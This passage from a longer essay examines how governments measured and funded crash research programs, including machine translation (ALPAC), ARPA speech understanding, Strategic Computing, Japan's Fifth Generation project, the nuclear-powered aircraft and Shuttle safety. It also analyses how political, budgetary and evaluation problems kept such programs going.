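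Missile defense could also adopt a threshold, such as hitting 90% of realistic targets, but proving that it had been met would be expensive. Showing with 95% confidence that the true hit rate is at least 90% would take 29 straight hits, because an interceptor that works 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of hitting 29 targets in a row. The program planned 19 intercept attempts between 1999 and 2005, and a perfect record would have supported a claim of only about 85% at the same confidence level. The 2017 test cost about $244 million, and 29 tests at that price would cost about $7 billion. The results would still not apply to an attack that differed from the tests.

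The fusion threshold showed that the program had missed its deadline but not how far it was from success, and the simulations that should have predicted this had been wrong. In 2012 a reasonable sponsor could have closed the facility based on its results, ten years before it succeeded. The threshold also did not measure the facility's contribution to maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions, which was the main reason Congress had paid for it. The laboratory did useful weapons research there before ignition, so officials could admit that they had missed the deadline and still make a respectable case for more money.

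## Earlier state programs to build machine intelligence

The fusion laboratory could compare energy out with energy in because physicists agree on how to measure energy. There is no agreed measure of intelligence, so governments that wanted intelligent machines have usually picked a task that takes people some intelligence, such as translating a text, and checked how well a machine did it.

### Machine translation

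In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. They had chosen the sentences in advance, and the translations were short and clear, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." Over the next decade the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation. The agencies wanted a computer to translate Russian technical writing into English indistinguishable from an American scientist's.

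In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964 the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the spending at about $20 million over ten years and said that the government still had "no reliable way" to measure the quality of a translation.

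One member, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, devised a way. He took six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. He then recruited 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well. Each rated 144 sentences, mixed together and with no indication of who or what had translated them, on a nine-point scale. A 9 meant that the sentence read like ordinary text, and a 5 meant that the reader could work out the general idea after considerable study. The students' average ratings were:

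| Translation | Intelligibility |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick (dictated) | 8.21 |
| Human, quick | 7.36 |
| Machine, best | 5.72 |
| Machine, middle | 5.50 |
| Machine, worst | 4.73 |

A translation can be clear but wrong, so Carroll also checked accuracy. After reading each translated sentence, the raters saw the original, or a careful English version of it, and judged how much it added to what they had understood. If it added a lot, the translation had lost much of the meaning. These ratings put the six translations in almost exactly the same order as the clarity ratings.

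ALPAC also asked whether poor translations might still be worth having because they were cheap. Machine translation without human correction cost $7.63 per thousand Russian words, compared with $21.60 for the government's cheapest human translation, a saving of $13.97. But each reader took about five minutes longer to read the machine's version, which cost the government 80 cents of that person's time, so the saving was gone once a translation had 18 readers. One agency sent about 90% of its translations to 175 people.

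ALPAC found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The committee concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It recommended that the government support linguistics as a science and build tools to help human translators.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, raises several fair objections. The committee printed the neat sentences of 1954 beside garbled output from the 1960s, as if ten years of work had made translation worse, but the later systems were translating unprepared text. The committee also considered only the American government's need for Russian documents. Actual spending on machine translation was probably closer to $12 million or $13 million. Two members had worked in the field and left it disillusioned, although no member depended on the program's budget.

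According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, although several projects had closed before it appeared and two universities continued their work into the 1970s. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* recounts that the National Science Foundation paid no further attention to the field until 1985.

Carroll's experiment was a good test, but it measured the systems only once, so it could not show how fast they were improving. He expected others to use his scale to track later machines' progress toward the human level. The government could have repeated the ratings cheaply every few years, but instead it stopped funding most of the systems. Thirty years later, Hutchins (1997) reported in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and Translation Tools* that the field still had no universally accepted measure.

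### Speech Understanding, 1971–76

Pierce criticized speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to that of turning water into gasoline, curing cancer or going to the Moon, and accused the field of glamour and deceit. Two years later the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began a program to build computers that could understand speech, this time with numerical targets.

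Bill Woods, who led the work at one of the contractors, described how the targets came about in Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). ARPA had asked a group of experts whether they could build a system in three years that handled 10,000 words, any speaker and a noisy room. After a couple of days they said no, but offered a reduced version. According to Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, it had to:

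- accept connected speech from many speakers;
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a limited task;
- misunderstand less than 10% of what people said;
- use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech;
- work within five years.

The experts also obtained permission to restrict users to an artificial grammar.

In September 1976 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy, a system that met the targets. People asked it for documents using a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and it misunderstood 5% of their requests. It needed about a tenth of the computing the targets allowed. Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in artificial intelligence to come true on time and within budget.

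Harpy's designers compiled in advance every sentence the grammar allowed into one large network of sounds. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing a permitted sentence. When someone spoke, Harpy compared the sounds with the paths, dropped paths that matched much worse than the best one, and chose the best match at the end. It could not recognize a sentence outside the network, even if the network contained every word in it.

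Restricting the grammar made the task much easier. If a grammar allows only 20 of the 1,000 words at a typical point in a sentence, a blind guess there is 50 times as likely to be right. The vocabulary is still 1,000 words, so a system would meet that part of the target with or without the grammar.

Results from a second Carnegie Mellon system, Hearsay-II, suggest how much this mattered. It got 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's grammar and 42% wrong with a richer one. Harpy also relied on sound patterns tuned to each speaker. In its designers' tests on spoken digits, its error rate was 2%, rising to 7% without the tuning and to 11% over the telephone.

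In Harpy's defense, people rely on context too. Woods described an experiment in which specialists tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Using only the spectrograms, they got about a quarter of the sounds wrong. When they could also search a vocabulary and consider which words made sense together, they identified 96% of the words. So it was legitimate to use grammar to resolve unclear sounds, and ARPA had agreed to it in 1971. But people can use context to understand sentences they have never met, whereas Harpy's designers had supplied every sentence it could recognize.

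Both sides of the dispute therefore had a point. Harpy met the written targets, but there was still no machine that people could simply talk to. The targets should have specified how free the grammar had to be. The contractors also worked on different tasks, which made their results hard to compare.

The program ended even though it met its targets. In November 1975, ten months before the demonstration, ARPA's program manager told the workshop that the program would end in another year and that the agency would probably struggle to maintain the same level of spending. ARPA then funded little work of this kind for about ten years.

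### Strategic Computing, 1983–93

In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, began Strategic Computing, a much larger program to advance "machine intelligence." It lasted ten years and cost about $1 billion, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that the computer scientist Robert Kahn conceived the program as "a source of patronage for his professional family." Kahn wanted to fund faster chips, new kinds of computer and better AI software for others to apply.

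This was hard to show to generals or members of Congress. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had the engineer Clinton Kelly help outline three military applications. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kelly and others looked for uses that Kahn's technology would probably make possible and that would interest the armed services. They settled on a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle management software for the Navy. Each was to have yearly demonstrations of increasing difficulty.

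The National Academies' *Historical Perspective* calls the objectives of the Autonomous Land Vehicle "qualitative". One was that it drive itself outdoors, on and off roads. The contractor, Martin Marietta, built an eight-wheeled vehicle that carried its own camera and computers. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes its first demonstration, in 1985, when it followed about a kilometer of road near Denver at roughly walking pace.

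Roland and Shiman title one part of their account of the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration." A team that has to show visitors a moving vehicle on a fixed date has good reason to choose whatever works on the demonstration road. The early software found the road largely by the difference in color between the pavement and the soil beside it, so shadows, mud and changes in the light could cause errors. University researchers were working on more general methods of computer vision, but trying a new method in the vehicle could spoil the next demonstration. Like the engineer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the contractor could earn credit for visible progress and very little for work that would help on other roads.

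The demonstrations were useful because they forced engineers to make cameras, computers and steering work together at the speed of a moving vehicle, which ruled out laboratory programs that took many minutes to analyze one picture. But the contractor knew the road in advance, which limited what the demonstrations could show.

DARPA closed the vehicle project toward the end of the 1980s. Strategic Computing never reached a clear finish, because DARPA shifted its attention to high-performance computing. Progress there was much easier to measure, since engineers can count a computer's calculations per second. The agency did not have to announce whether it had achieved machine intelligence.

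DARPA later found a better way to test vehicles. In 2005 it offered $2 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over 132 miles of desert, and revealed the exact route only two hours before the start. Five vehicles finished. In a similar race the year before, none had gone eight miles. The teams could not tune their software to a particular stretch of road, so finishing was good evidence that a vehicle could cope with unfamiliar desert, though not with city traffic.

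### The Fifth Generation project, 1982–92

Japan's trade ministry had started the Fifth Generation project a year before Strategic Computing, and American officials used the Japanese plans to argue for their own program. The project was to produce computers for "knowledge information processing," which would reason, converse in ordinary language and translate. The ministry also hoped to refute the charge that Japan lived off foreign ideas.

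A new research institute called ICOT ran the project, with engineers on loan from Japanese computer companies. It narrowed the work to logic programming, in which a programmer gives a computer facts and rules and lets it derive the consequences. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and a list of parents, the computer can work out everyone's grandparents. ICOT's researchers designed computers that performed many such steps at once, and a language called KL1 for programming them.

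The project had a numerical target for logical inferences per second. Its computers reached about 150 million, within the planned range. But most of the applications remained demonstrations, and none of the machines could hold the kind of conversation described in the early plans.

Inferences per second was not a good measure of reasoning, because reasoning is not mainly a matter of doing many deductions quickly. If a problem offers ten possible rules at every step, a computer has to examine ten times as many possibilities to look one step further ahead, so one that is a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. People reason well largely because they ignore most of the possibilities, and inferences per second doesn't measure that ability.

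Outside researchers who evaluated the results in 1992 were fairly generous. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a uniform and efficient basis for designing both machines and software, and for the "enormous gains" it had obtained from parallel computing. Bibel was himself a specialist in automated reasoning. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, drew on an "insider's view", having worked at the institute for a year on an American grant. Both disclosed these connections, and few people outside the field could have judged the work. But specialists in logic programming would naturally ask whether ICOT had advanced their field, which was a much easier test than the one implied by the ministry's original promises.

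Defenders of the project also argue that it trained people. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the number of young engineers it employed at around 100. At roughly $4 million per engineer, training alone would be a poor justification. The engineers' original work on parallel programming is a better one. Any large research program trains people, though, so defenders could make the training argument however badly a project had done. Testing it would require knowing what the same engineers would have learned at their companies.

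Funding for the Fifth Generation project continued past its planned ten years. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) described plans for a follow-on, mainly to move ICOT's software to ordinary computers, which had become so fast that special machines for logic were hard to justify.

### The common-task method

DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s and ran the research differently. Its program manager, Charles Wayne, made every team work on the same problem and compete on the same test. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) defines a "common task" by a formal numerical measure and a shared body of training data. Anyone may then enter the competition.

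In speech recognition, the organizers gave every team the same recordings and transcripts to develop their systems with. On a set date, the teams received new recordings without transcripts and sent back their systems' output. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a separate government agency, scored all the results the same way. The teams then met to explain their methods, and the cycle began again with new recordings.

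The score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "send three ships to the gulf" and the computer writes "send the ships to gulf", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, for an error rate of 33%.

Some researchers disliked being tested twice a year. But the regular scores helped Wayne win over sponsors, and taking part became so useful that some groups joined without funding, according to *Emerging trends*, Kenneth Church's tribute to Wayne. Liberman (2018) argues in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* that the common tasks also created research communities that spanned organizations and countries.

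Speech recognition then improved for three decades. DARPA began with tasks of about 1,000 words, like Harpy's, and raised the vocabulary to as many as 64,000. Ordinary telephone conversation was harder. In the early 2000s the best systems still got 25% to 30% of the words wrong, and a new DARPA program aimed to cut that rate by a factor of five in five years, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. Researchers reached that level about nine years late, in 2016, when a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of conversations, about the same as professional transcribers'.

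Over those 14 years the error rate fell by an average of about 10% a year, slowly for much of the 2000s and much faster once researchers adopted large neural networks. A typical yearly gain would have been nearly invisible in a demonstration. A 500-word test can easily miss a drop in the error rate from 27.5% to about 25%, because two equally good systems often differ by three points by chance. With 20,000 words, the typical chance difference is about half a point. Large shared tests let researchers recognize small improvements, keep them and build on each other's work.

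The hidden recordings prevented teams from tuning a system to the test as Martin Marietta could tune its vehicle to the road. The common data also ended the confusion of the 1970s, when each contractor had chosen its own task. That confusion may have delayed the adoption of statistical methods. At Carnegie Mellon in 1974, James Baker had shown that his statistical system, Dragon, could recognize speech more accurately than Hearsay-I, an earlier system built from separate expert modules, though Dragon ran five to ten times more slowly. Statistical methods became standard only after they had repeatedly done better on the common tests.

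The method probably explains only part of the progress. Over the same period, computers became thousands of times faster and collections of recorded speech grew enormously. DARPA's many years of steady funding also helped, according to Interactive AI Magazine. But computers improved in the 1970s too, and many more people could use faster machines to improve speech recognition once they could all see which methods performed best.

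### What a task score leaves out

The word error rate counts every word error equally. In the example about the ships, writing "the" for "three" could result in the wrong number of ships being sent, while leaving out the second "the" does no harm. Translation has a similar problem. In 2002 IBM researchers introduced an automatic score that counts how many short runs of words a machine's translation shares with human translations. It finally gave the field an inexpensive common measure, but a translation that drops the word "not" can reverse the meaning and still score almost as well.

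Scoring systems on a common task also does not show whether the task was worth choosing. Church (1991) wrote of machine translation that a badly chosen application is often hard to evaluate satisfactorily. The usual scores compare the output of a machine working alone with a correct answer, although in practice people usually work with the machine. Yvette Graham, in a chapter for the OECD, therefore proposes measuring how much human effort a system saves. ALPAC did a simple version of this in 1966, when it counted readers' extra time as a cost of machine translation.

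Intelligence is harder to score than any of these tasks because nobody has agreed on what to sample. In a speech recognition test, the error rate on a few hours of telephone calls is a fair estimate of the rate on similar calls. Scoring intelligence the same way would require a list of everything an intelligent machine should be able to do and a fair sample from it. Any particular list leaves out something that a critic considers essential, and once a program publishes its list, researchers can prepare for the items on it. The benchmarks that AI companies report today have the same weaknesses.

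Researchers may also complete a task without settling the question that made them choose it. In 1964 Victor Yngve, who led the translation research at MIT, wrote that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text. Millions of people now rely on machine translation every day, but researchers still disagree about whether the machines understand anything. If a government had made translation its test of machine understanding, success at translation would not have settled the question.

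A sponsor who wants general ability could follow the desert race's example and have outsiders write new tasks after a system is finished. A good result would show that the system can handle tasks its builders had not prepared for. But the sponsor would still have to choose the outsiders, and their idea of a fair task would in effect define intelligence for the program.

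## Where the money goes and why it is hard to stop

A sponsor with a valid test can use it to move money, as Manhattan Project officials did when they dropped the centrifuge for more promising ways of enriching uranium. Without such a test, officials still have to divide a budget every year, and they tend to spread it among places and groups whose support they need. Researchers tend to keep doing their old work under a new name. The sponsor also has trouble ending the work once it has begun.

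### Jobs in every district

Americans use "pork barrel" for spending that legislators steer to their own districts. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines six federal programs to develop technology for commercial use: a supersonic airliner, NASA's experimental communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. Linda Cohen, an economist, said in an interview that only the satellites were worth their cost, though she also counted the solar cells as a technical success (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). Research money buys information about whether something will work, so she did not call a program a failure just because its product never sold. In her view a program failed if the information was bad and officials did not change their plans, as happened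 in four of the six.

The Clinch River breeder reactor, in Tennessee, is the clearest example. Breeder reactors make more fuel than they use. Planners in the 1960s expected electricity demand to grow fast, uranium to be scarce and conventional reactors to sell well, so they thought the country would need a breeder industry by 1990. By 1975, Cohen said, none of this was still true. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years while cost estimates rose, and it cut smaller research on breeders to help pay for it. The project had subcontractors all over the country.

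According to The American Prospect, Cohen and Noll argue that costs and benefits have the most influence in the first debate over whether to start a program, when canceling it would destroy only potential jobs. After building begins the jobs are real, so pressure from the districts is strongest at about the time when bad news arrives. From data on votes in Congress, they also found that district spending influences votes on mid-sized projects the most. Small projects bring a district too little money to sway its representative, and very large ones attract so much attention that party and ideology matter more.

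This is good evidence that geography protects programs, but it does not show that untestable goals make the problem worse, because a breeder reactor is fairly easy to test. Better evidence comes from the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had weakened the military case for federal research and officials justified it by "competitiveness" instead. *Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll, 1995) describes a Pentagon program for technologies with both military and civilian uses. The law required the program to award all its money by competition, but in the 1994 budget members of Congress reserved more than a quarter of the money for projects they named, many of them in California. The program's head persuaded Congress to withdraw the list by paying for the same projects out of other funds.

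Cohen and Noll point out that California also had advantages unrelated to politics. It had many defense manufacturers, which were used to joint projects and government paperwork. Since nobody had a measure of competitiveness, an outsider could not tell from the awards whether merit or politics had decided them.

The National Institutes of Health are a strong counterexample. The American Prospect notes that they give out large sums with little interference of this kind, even though much of the money goes toward goals as vague as conquering cancer. Their reviewers cannot rank proposals by how much each will help conquer cancer, but they can judge whether an experiment is well designed, and Congress mostly leaves the choice to them. So how widely money is spread probably depends at least as much on who picks the projects as on how clear the goal is. However, specialist reviewers may favor the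 kind of work they already do.

### Renaming work instead of changing it

A crash program usually needs scientists to work on something new. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates the cost of getting them to do so. The National Institutes of Health sometimes set money aside for a topic and invite proposals on it. Myers used software to measure how closely each invitation matched scientists' earlier publications, giving extra weight to rare subjects that appeared in both, and then looked at who applied.

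More money drew more applicants, but a topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Moving a scientist one standard deviation away from familiar topics took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the figure as an extra $1 million a year.

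A move of one standard deviation is small. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one would be testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would want about four times the expected funding to choose the HIV project over the dengue one. Expected funding is the size of a grant times the chance of winning it, so a fourfold increase could mean going from a one-in-five chance at $400,000 to the same chance at $1.6 million.

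Scientists' reluctance to move into new areas is reasonable, since laboratory equipment is expensive and expertise takes years to acquire. Undark (2025) describes a study of about 30 million papers and patents from 1970 to 2020 which found that scientists who made such moves faced a penalty.

Rewriting a proposal takes perhaps a week. A scientist can describe an existing dengue project as preparation for an HIV vaccine, and a sponsor who cannot test progress toward the goal will find it hard to tell this from a real change of direction. This relabeling lets scientists collect the new money without changing what they study. Whole institutions can do it too. Cohen and Noll describe how federal laboratories, facing defense cuts, looked for a new role and began to market their expertise as a way to help American companies. The government's roughly 700 laboratories spent $25 billion a year, so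 a new description could cover a great deal of old work.

Relabeled work may still be good. Myers also found that the higher cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. The main harm is that the sponsor overestimates how much research it has added. If $600 million of a $1 billion program goes to projects that would have continued anyway, the program has added only $400 million of research, but its reports will show the full $1 billion. A sponsor could check for this by comparing each new grant with the same team's earlier publications, as Myers did by computer. The Genesis Mission, with its hundreds of awards, would be an easy place to try this.

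### The soft budget constraint

Suppose a government has spent 10 on a project and learns that it will need another 10 to finish. The finished project will return 12. Stopping now returns nothing, so paying another 10 to get 12 is the better choice. But the project will have cost 20 and returned 12, a loss of 8, and the government would not have started it had it known the total cost.

This is a soft budget constraint. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a situation in which a funder cannot hold a project to a fixed budget, so the project can later get more money than would have seemed efficient at the start. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in 1979 to explain why socialist governments kept rescuing failing state firms. It differs from the mistake of throwing good money after bad, because the government in the example is right to ignore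 the first 10 and right to pay the second.

The prospect of the second payment also affects who applies for the first. In a 1995 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin, some projects are fast and profitable, while others are slow and need a second payment. Applicants know which kind they have, but the funder finds out only after the first payment. Applicants benefit if their project is finished, even at a loss to the funder, and suffer if it is abandoned. Those with slow projects will therefore apply if they expect a second payment and stay away if they expect a refusal. The funder would like to promise never to pay twice, but applicants can see that it will want to break the promise.

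Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money among separate funders, so that the first cannot afford the second payment alone. Suppose, for example, that a finished slow project returns 30 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The first funder can raise the chance of success, p, by supervising the project, which costs it 18.75p². If it has all the money, it will choose p = 0.8. The expected return is then 24 and supervision costs 12, which leaves 12, as in the earlier example, so it makes the second payment of 10.

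Now suppose a second funder has to supply that 10 in exchange for a share s of any return. The first funder keeps less of the reward, so it supervises less, and the chance of success falls to 0.8(1 − s). The second funder cannot see how well the first is supervising, but it can work out this incentive. Its expected return is:

30 × s × 0.8(1 − s) = 24s(1 − s)

The most a funder can get back is 6, at a half share. Nobody will pay 10 for that, so the project stops. People with slow projects can foresee this and do not apply.

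Maskin concedes that such models assume, without explaining why, that the single funder cannot keep its promise. A funder known for being tough might deter slow projects even if the money were not divided. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, add that a government has more reason than a bank to continue because it also cares about jobs. If finishing a project costs 10 and returns only 7, a government that values the jobs at 4 will still pay to finish it.

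An untestable goal makes this worse because the funder has only an estimate of the return, usually from people whose salaries depend on the answer. A program without an endpoint also has no final payment. If the staff can credibly say every year that another 10 will produce 12, paying looks sensible every year. A funder that pays 10 five times before receiving its 12 has lost 38.

### Settled and unsettled science

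A funder that cannot stop bad projects can try to avoid starting them. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, argue that socialist governments did this by having committees and experts screen projects in advance, which delayed innovation and led them to reject some promising ideas. These governments also ran fewer parallel projects than a market economy would, especially where each project was small and likely to fail. A market with many investors can start more projects because it can stop the bad ones later.

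Screening projects in advance works when experts already know what will succeed. Maskin and Xu use this to explain why the Soviet Union did well in aerospace, where engineers understood the physics from the start, and badly in computers, where the science was new.

Two industries are not much evidence, and the Soviet military's urgent demand for rockets may have mattered as much as the maturity of the science. The Manhattan Project is a partial exception, since one government paid for all of it but managers could still test rival methods and drop the weak ones. Good intermediate tests can therefore partly substitute for settled science. A program to conquer cancer in 1971, or to build reasoning machines in 1982, had neither. America's many investors are also little help when the government is the only buyer, so an American crash program can resemble a small centralized economy.

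### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The American program to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which began in 1946, allows a test of all three patterns. A reactor would supply the heat that jet engines normally get from burning fuel, so a bomber could stay in the air far longer than any other. GAO reviewed the program after it ended and put its cost at $1.04 billion. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and the contractors had not built a prototype. Jet engines had run on reactor heat on the ground. In the 1950s, a modified bomber had carried a working reactor to test the crew's shielding, but it flew on conventional engines.

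The program's aim changed repeatedly. GAO listed eight successive versions:

| Aim | Period |
|---|---|
| demonstrate nuclear flight | April 1952 – May 1953 |
| applied research | May 1953 – November 1954 |
| develop a nuclear bomber, Weapon System 125-A | November 1954 – December 1956 |
| experimental development, with no flight planned | January – March 1957 |
| experimental development, with flight planned | April 1957 – February 1958 |
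| fly a militarily useful aircraft | March – October 1958 |
| develop an aircraft that stays aloft and launches missiles | October 1958 – July 1959 |
| research leading to large reactor experiments | July 1959 – March 1961 |

Anyone could have checked whether an aircraft had flown on nuclear power, but it was much harder to judge whether such an aircraft would be militarily useful, because ballistic missiles and ordinary bombers were improving quickly in the same years. An Air Force official told GAO that the ultimate goal had shifted as planners weighed what seemed technically possible against what the Air Force needed.

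Some of these changes were largely in name. For example, the aircraft companies' contracts of December 1955 essentially continued their earlier ones. But others had real consequences, and GAO counted about $17 million of new facilities that the program used little or not at all. One was an $8 million building in Idaho for testing flight engines, which was used only for storage. Officials later assigned it to a space reactor project. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had paid for the reactors, argued that the program's materials and shielding research had been of great value to the space effort. This may be true, but the program had produced no aircraft by then.

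Pursuing early flight, the one goal that people could test, also took money away from harder work. In July 1959 the Pentagon's research director wrote that the program had mostly consisted of "attempts to find short cuts to early flight." Most of the money had gone to whatever might fly soonest, and only a very small share had gone toward a high-performance reactor. After 13 years and about $900 million, the program was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly."

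The program continued for another 20 months after that damning judgment. GAO counted at least 14 reviews of it from 1955 to 1960. Most of the review groups made short visits and then disbanded. One group spent a day at each of four contractors and five days in meetings in Washington before advising on the whole program. Only one of the 28 members of five such groups served on more than one. In 1957 three groups called for significant changes, and the program changed its aim and continued. President Kennedy canceled it in March 1961, two months after taking office.

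A small purchase shows how keeping options open can become expensive. In 1958 the commission was unsure whether it would need more yttrium, a metal for the reactors, so it paid about $553,000 to keep a plant running for seven months until it could decide. The program never used the material. Preserving the option may have been sensible, but putting the plant on standby for the same period would have cost about $36,000, roughly one-fifteenth as much.

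The nuclear aircraft program had two main funders, an arrangement that Dewatripont and Maskin recommend. The Air Force paid $518 million and the Atomic Energy Commission $508 million. But Congress supplied the money for both, and neither had to earn it back. Each could also leave hard decisions to the other. The commission said it would be deplorable to develop a reactor for flight and then discover that nobody needed it, yet in one case it waited more than two years for the Pentagon to decide. Dividing the money probably helps only if each funder is accountable for its own share.

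The case gives much weaker support to the idea that geography decides where the money goes. GAO reports that a committee compared four engine companies for the largest award and chose General Electric because it had experience with both engines and reactors. The main work did take place in Ohio, Connecticut, Texas, Georgia, Tennessee and Idaho, roughly as one would expect if officials were spreading jobs around.

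### Directed-energy weapons

Programs can also continue without enough money to finish. In 1984 the office running the Strategic Defense Initiative expected to need $5.7 billion over six years for research on lasers and particle beams, which would destroy missiles with energy instead of a collision. The government could then decide whether to build full demonstrations. According to GAO, the office had spent $4.9 billion over nine years by the end of fiscal year 1993 and was still not ready for those decisions.

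| Technology | Planned, 1984 | Spent by 1993 | Objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser in space | $1,121 million | $873 million | 3 of 4 |
| Ground-based lasers | $1,721 million | $1,244 million | 1 of 5 |
| Particle beams | $747 million | $840 million | 4 of 8 |
| Tracking targets and aiming | $1,298 million | $1,584 million | some |

Annual spending peaked at $827 million in 1988 and fell to $162 million in 1993. Officials said they needed another $777 million and four more years to finish the work but asked for only $103 million for 1994. At that rate the work would take about seven and a half years. They had reason to complain, because stretching out a program raises its total cost and inflation reduces what later funding can buy. The Soviet collapse had also removed the threat that justified the weapons. Still, while spending fell by four-fifths, the office did not decide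 to drop any of its three main weapons, although it changed the ground-based laser into a space-based one after meeting one of its five objectives.

Another funder made that decision. Congress ordered the Pentagon to move long-term research out of the missile defense office, and the new space-based laser went to the Army. The Army would have had to pay for the laser out of its own budget, and gave it no money for 1994. This case fits Dewatripont and Maskin's argument much better than the nuclear aircraft does.

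### Parallel bets and the power to drop them

Spreading money widely is sometimes right, as Nelson's fighter prototypes showed. The case for funding several approaches is strongest where the science is least settled, which is also where Qian and Xu expect central funders to back too few.

Parallel bets can also make it easier to stop. If another team could turn the next 10 into 15, a funder with a fixed budget has good reason to abandon a project that would turn it into 12. Maskin and Xu describe a similar effect in banking, where lenders with good new projects available are less inclined to rescue old ones. The effect depends on whether the funder can compare the teams and is willing to choose between them. The nuclear aircraft program spent about four-fifths of its money on two engine designs, one that heated air directly in the reactor and one that carried the heat to the engine in liquid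 metal. It was still funding both when it ended, ten years after the contracts began.

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) shows that a government can do better. It funds risky energy technologies, and its program directors set milestones with each team and follow the work closely. In a 2020 study of the agency, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that directors revise milestones as a project develops and cut weak projects. Revising milestones can hide failure, as some of the missile defense tests showed. But ARPA-E directors oversee many projects, so they do not need any particular one to survive, and ending one frees money for the others.

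ARPA-E's methods would not carry over easily to a large crash program. Its projects are small and short, so few members of Congress have a reason to defend any one of them. Larger programs also have less room to admit failure. The Cato Institute, a think tank skeptical of government spending, observes that supporters may be reluctant to allow many failures because opponents will cite them as proof that the whole program has failed.

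The American Prospect suggests that Congress could limit its own power over projects before the first contract, when no jobs are yet at stake. Congress did something similar with military bases, letting a commission draw up a list of closures that it could reject only as a whole. Such a limit would protect a director who wanted to drop a project, but the director would still need evidence about which one to drop. That evidence is much easier to get in battery research than in cancer research.

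## What happens to safety work

Evidence about safety is scarce even in programs with good tests, because the best result of safety work is an accident that does not happen. There are two plausible views on whether vague goals make this worse.

One view is that safety work suffers more when a program's goal cannot be measured. Such a program reports a substitute measure, which seldom includes safety, and rewarding the measured work draws effort away from the rest, as in the two-task model. The other view is that clear goals are more dangerous. When a result can be checked and has a deadline, it is easy to press people hard, and each week they spend on safety counts as a week's delay. A program with no clear endpoint has less reason to hurry.

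### Routine access to space

On July 4, 1982, President Reagan said that the Space Shuttle's first priority was to become "fully operational and cost-effective in providing routine access to space." Nobody had defined "routine," so NASA judged its progress largely by the number of flights a year. This measure made sense at first because more flights spread the program's fixed costs. If those costs were $2 billion a year, flying 24 times instead of 9 would reduce the fixed cost per flight from $222 million to $83 million.

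NASA had to keep lowering the flight forecasts that had puzzled Soviet analysts. The highest figure below comes from GAO and the others from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

| Plan or result | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| Original plan | up to 60 |
| Early plan after the 1982 test flights | about 52 |
| 1985 projection for 1990 | 24 |
| Schedule for 1986 | 15 |
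| Actual flights in 1985 | 9 |

Even nine flights strained the program. NASA had put off buying spare parts to pay for more urgent things, and by the spring of 1986 it had received 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed. To prepare Challenger for its last flight, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters. Some contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more.

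The safety program shrank during the same years. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a headquarters staff of 20. Two of them worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth. The Marshall center in Alabama, which managed the booster rockets, lost safety staff as the flight rate rose. Its safety director reported to the official in charge of developing the hardware.

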